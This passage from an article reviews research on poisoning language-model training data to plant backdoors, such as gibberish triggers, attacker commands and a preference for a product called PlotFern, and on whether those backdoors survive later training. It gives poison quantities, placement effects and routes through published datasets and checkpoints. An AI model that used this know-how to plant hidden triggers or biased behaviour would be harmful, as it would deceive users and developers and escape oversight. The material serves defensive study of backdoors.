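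Shuffling the poison into the training data worked best overall. Putting it last worked well with 100 or more samples at a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate declined towards zero, as it does in many training schedules. Oddly, 20 poisoned samples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of training but not at the end.

### Why a success rate near 100% can mislead

The three Pythia backdoors started out almost equally successful and then faded differently. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't reflect whether a backdoor becomes stronger after reaching that limit, even if the added strength would help the backdoor survive later training.

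An invented example shows how later training affects the number of poisoned files needed. The log-odds of a success rate *s* are ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. Suppose 250 poisoned files produce a 50% success rate at the end of pretraining, each doubling of the number of files adds *g* = 2 to the log-odds, and later training subtracts *d* = 6.

| Poisoned files | Success rate after pretraining | Success rate after later training |
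|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 88% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 4,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |

A researcher who stopped at the end of pretraining would see little reason to use more than 1,000 files. Yet going from 1,000 to 4,000 makes the difference between a backdoor that mostly disappears and one that mostly survives. For the same success rate before and after,

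*N*_last = *N*_install × 2^(*d*/*g*),

which here means eight times as many files.

This multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining corpus. If the number of poisoned files needed to install a backdoor doesn't grow with the corpus, the higher number needed for it to last could also stay constant, as long as developers don't lengthen the later stages along with the corpus. The formula also holds only if more poison always helps. It didn't help in the Llama experiment with the poison at the start, where no number of files may have been enough.

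### Training against the planted behaviour

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested the effect of later training that targets the planted behaviour. German answers stood in for harmful ones, so they built a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 German questions with English answers. This corresponds to teaching a model to respond harmlessly to harmful requests.

They first used it on two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 samples with 90 or 180 poisoned ones. About 100 corrective samples reduced the success rate to below 30% for both, though not to zero. The team suspects that OpenAI's service adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which might have made the backdoor unusually easy to remove.

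For Pythia, which had been poisoned during continued pretraining, the later training used all 2,000 samples. The success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions on a separate set of 52,000 examples.

This is fairly weak evidence that a developer would remove an unknown backdoor, because the corrective data addressed exactly the behaviour that the team had planted. The comparison is reasonable for attacks that cause harmful answers, since developers who worry about such answers do train against them. But nobody is likely to collect 2,000 examples that teach a model not to recommend PlotFern. The team say they haven't assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training.

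### Four behaviours in finished chatbots

Zhang and colleagues had already tested persistence with a more realistic training sequence. They pretrained models of five sizes, with separate models for each planted behaviour. The later training used no poisoned data. It consisted of fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe responses, and training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The poison was 100 million tokens of conversations between a user and an assistant, or 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. The attacker in this scenario doesn't know how the developer will mark the turns of a conversation, so the team used the formats of five other models and left out the one their own chatbots would use.

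Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable in the finished chatbots:

- **Gibberish:** with the trigger, poisoned models produced it in response to up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models.
- **Repeating the prompt:** the trigger still worked better than a handwritten request in the larger models.
- **Preferences and false beliefs:** poisoned models consistently leaned towards the attacker's choice, with no trigger.
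- **Compliance with harmful requests:** poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones in any consistent way.

The last result leaves it unclear whether safety training removed a working backdoor. The team couldn't easily measure most of the attacks before the models had learned to hold conversations, so they don't know how well the models had learned this one. The trigger still changed the output, often into incoherent text. They suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn to give a coherent harmful answer.

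Gibberish was the only behaviour for which the team looked for the smallest amount of poison that lasts through later training. They tried poisoning 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens, and the effect clearly persisted at 0.001% and above. At 0.001%, the poison amounts to a million tokens, about two and a half times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to install much the same behaviour. By this measure, making gibberish last doesn't seem to take vastly more poison than installing it.

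The comparison is different when we count documents instead of tokens, because a million tokens is probably over 3,000 poisoned conversations, more than ten times the 250 documents. Each gibberish reply was only 256 bytes long, so a typical poisoned conversation probably had no more than 300 tokens. The tested rates were a factor of ten apart, so the true minimum could be anywhere between about 100,000 and a million tokens.

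### A preference for one product

The third behaviour is closest to what the makers of PlotFern want. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. In the poisoned conversations, a user asked for a comparison and the assistant always favoured the attacker's product or gave the wrong answer. The team wrote 50 questions for each pair, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing.

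If all 100 comparisons received equal shares of the poison, each got about a million tokens, as much text as 670 average source files. That is a feasible amount for one attacker. But it is also 25,000 tokens per training question, so the same questions must have appeared many times with very similar answers. Deduplication might have removed much of this poison.

The test was also easier to pass than a real attack would be. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, one for each product, and counted the attack as successful if the answer with the attacker's product was more likely. A model can give the PlotFern answer the higher probability and still use an established library whenever someone asks for a chart. The team didn't test preferences at poisoning rates below 0.1%, so the minimum may be lower.

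Later training could also remove much of the preference. If it shrank as much as the effects that Graf and colleagues measured after clean instruction training, an increase of 20 percentage points in favour of PlotFern at the end of pretraining would fall to eight points or fewer. The remaining increase might still be useful to whoever planted the files, since it would affect everyone who asks for a chart.

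### Why a command backdoor lasted

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. At first this seems to conflict with the result for Pythia, whose German backdoor almost entirely disappeared. The table compares the main cases.

| Planted behaviour | Poison in pretraining | Did later data target the behaviour? | Effect that remained |
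|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to German | batches with 10% to 100% poison | yes, German questions with English answers | almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.1% of tokens | yes, safe responses to harmful requests | no consistent loss of safety |
| Gibberish | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | no | up to 100% of prompts |
| Product preference | 0.1% of tokens | no | consistent preference |
| Attacker's command | 0.1% of tokens | no | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, depending on the trigger |

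The pattern suggests that the content of the later training matters a great deal. Harmful requests are an especially clear case, because Zhang and colleagues took the requests in their poison from the same dataset they later used for safety training. The models first saw such requests with a trigger and a harmful answer, then saw similar ones without the trigger and with a safe answer. Clarke and colleagues found that this kind of contrast can strengthen a backdoor, but they mixed the two sets together, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on the safe answers last.

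Contradiction can't be the whole explanation, though. When the backdoor was planted at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the unrelated instructions that followed were enough to erase it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour from Anthropic's "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden triggers. Anthropic's researchers had planted that behaviour by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and Souly and colleagues note that it persisted more in larger models.

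The wording of the poison probably matters too. In the agent study, documents that stated the rule in prose had a far more lasting effect than imitation conversations with the same number of tokens. The team thinks this is because clean post-training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about when to use the attacker's command. Documentation that recommends PlotFern for charts is closer to a stated rule than ordinary code that demonstrates its use. The documentation may well have the more lasting effect, but nobody has tested this for a library.

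Model size explains less, because the backdoor lasted in the agents, which had at most 4 billion parameters, and not in the Pythia model, which had 6.9 billion. The amount of poison is harder to rule out, because the agents were trained on about half a million poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 250.

For code models, the most important later data is probably other code. Fine-tuning examples that draw charts with established libraries would directly counter the bias toward PlotFern. In reinforcement learning, a program that imports PlotFern would fail its tests if the developer hadn't installed the library on the test machine, and the model would learn to avoid the library. An insecure method that passes the same tests would get the full reward, so this stage might do nothing to discourage it. The experiments above don't test these expectations.

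### Poison that enters after pretraining

An attacker can avoid most of this later training by getting poison into one of the later stages, where the datasets are also much smaller. GPT-3.5-turbo needed only 50 to 90 poisoned samples to learn the switch to German, and these may be mixed with only a few thousand clean examples. More elaborate behaviour takes more samples, such as the roughly 1,000 used for the hidden command in *SilentCall*.

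Getting poisoned examples into the post-training data is the harder part for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies often check this data by hand, which they could never do for a pretraining corpus. Someone can read all of a 10,000-example dataset, and 90 poisoned examples would be nearly 1% of it. The attacker's best chance may be with developers who download ready-made datasets or models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

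Someone who publishes a dataset for fine-tuning can choose both the number of poisoned examples and their share, but other developers may filter the dataset, mix it with their own data or train further afterwards. Someone who publishes a checkpoint, like the attacker in the study by Tran and colleagues, can keep adding examples until the backdoor works, so the number hardly matters. But the backdoor may not survive if the person who downloads the model fine-tunes it.
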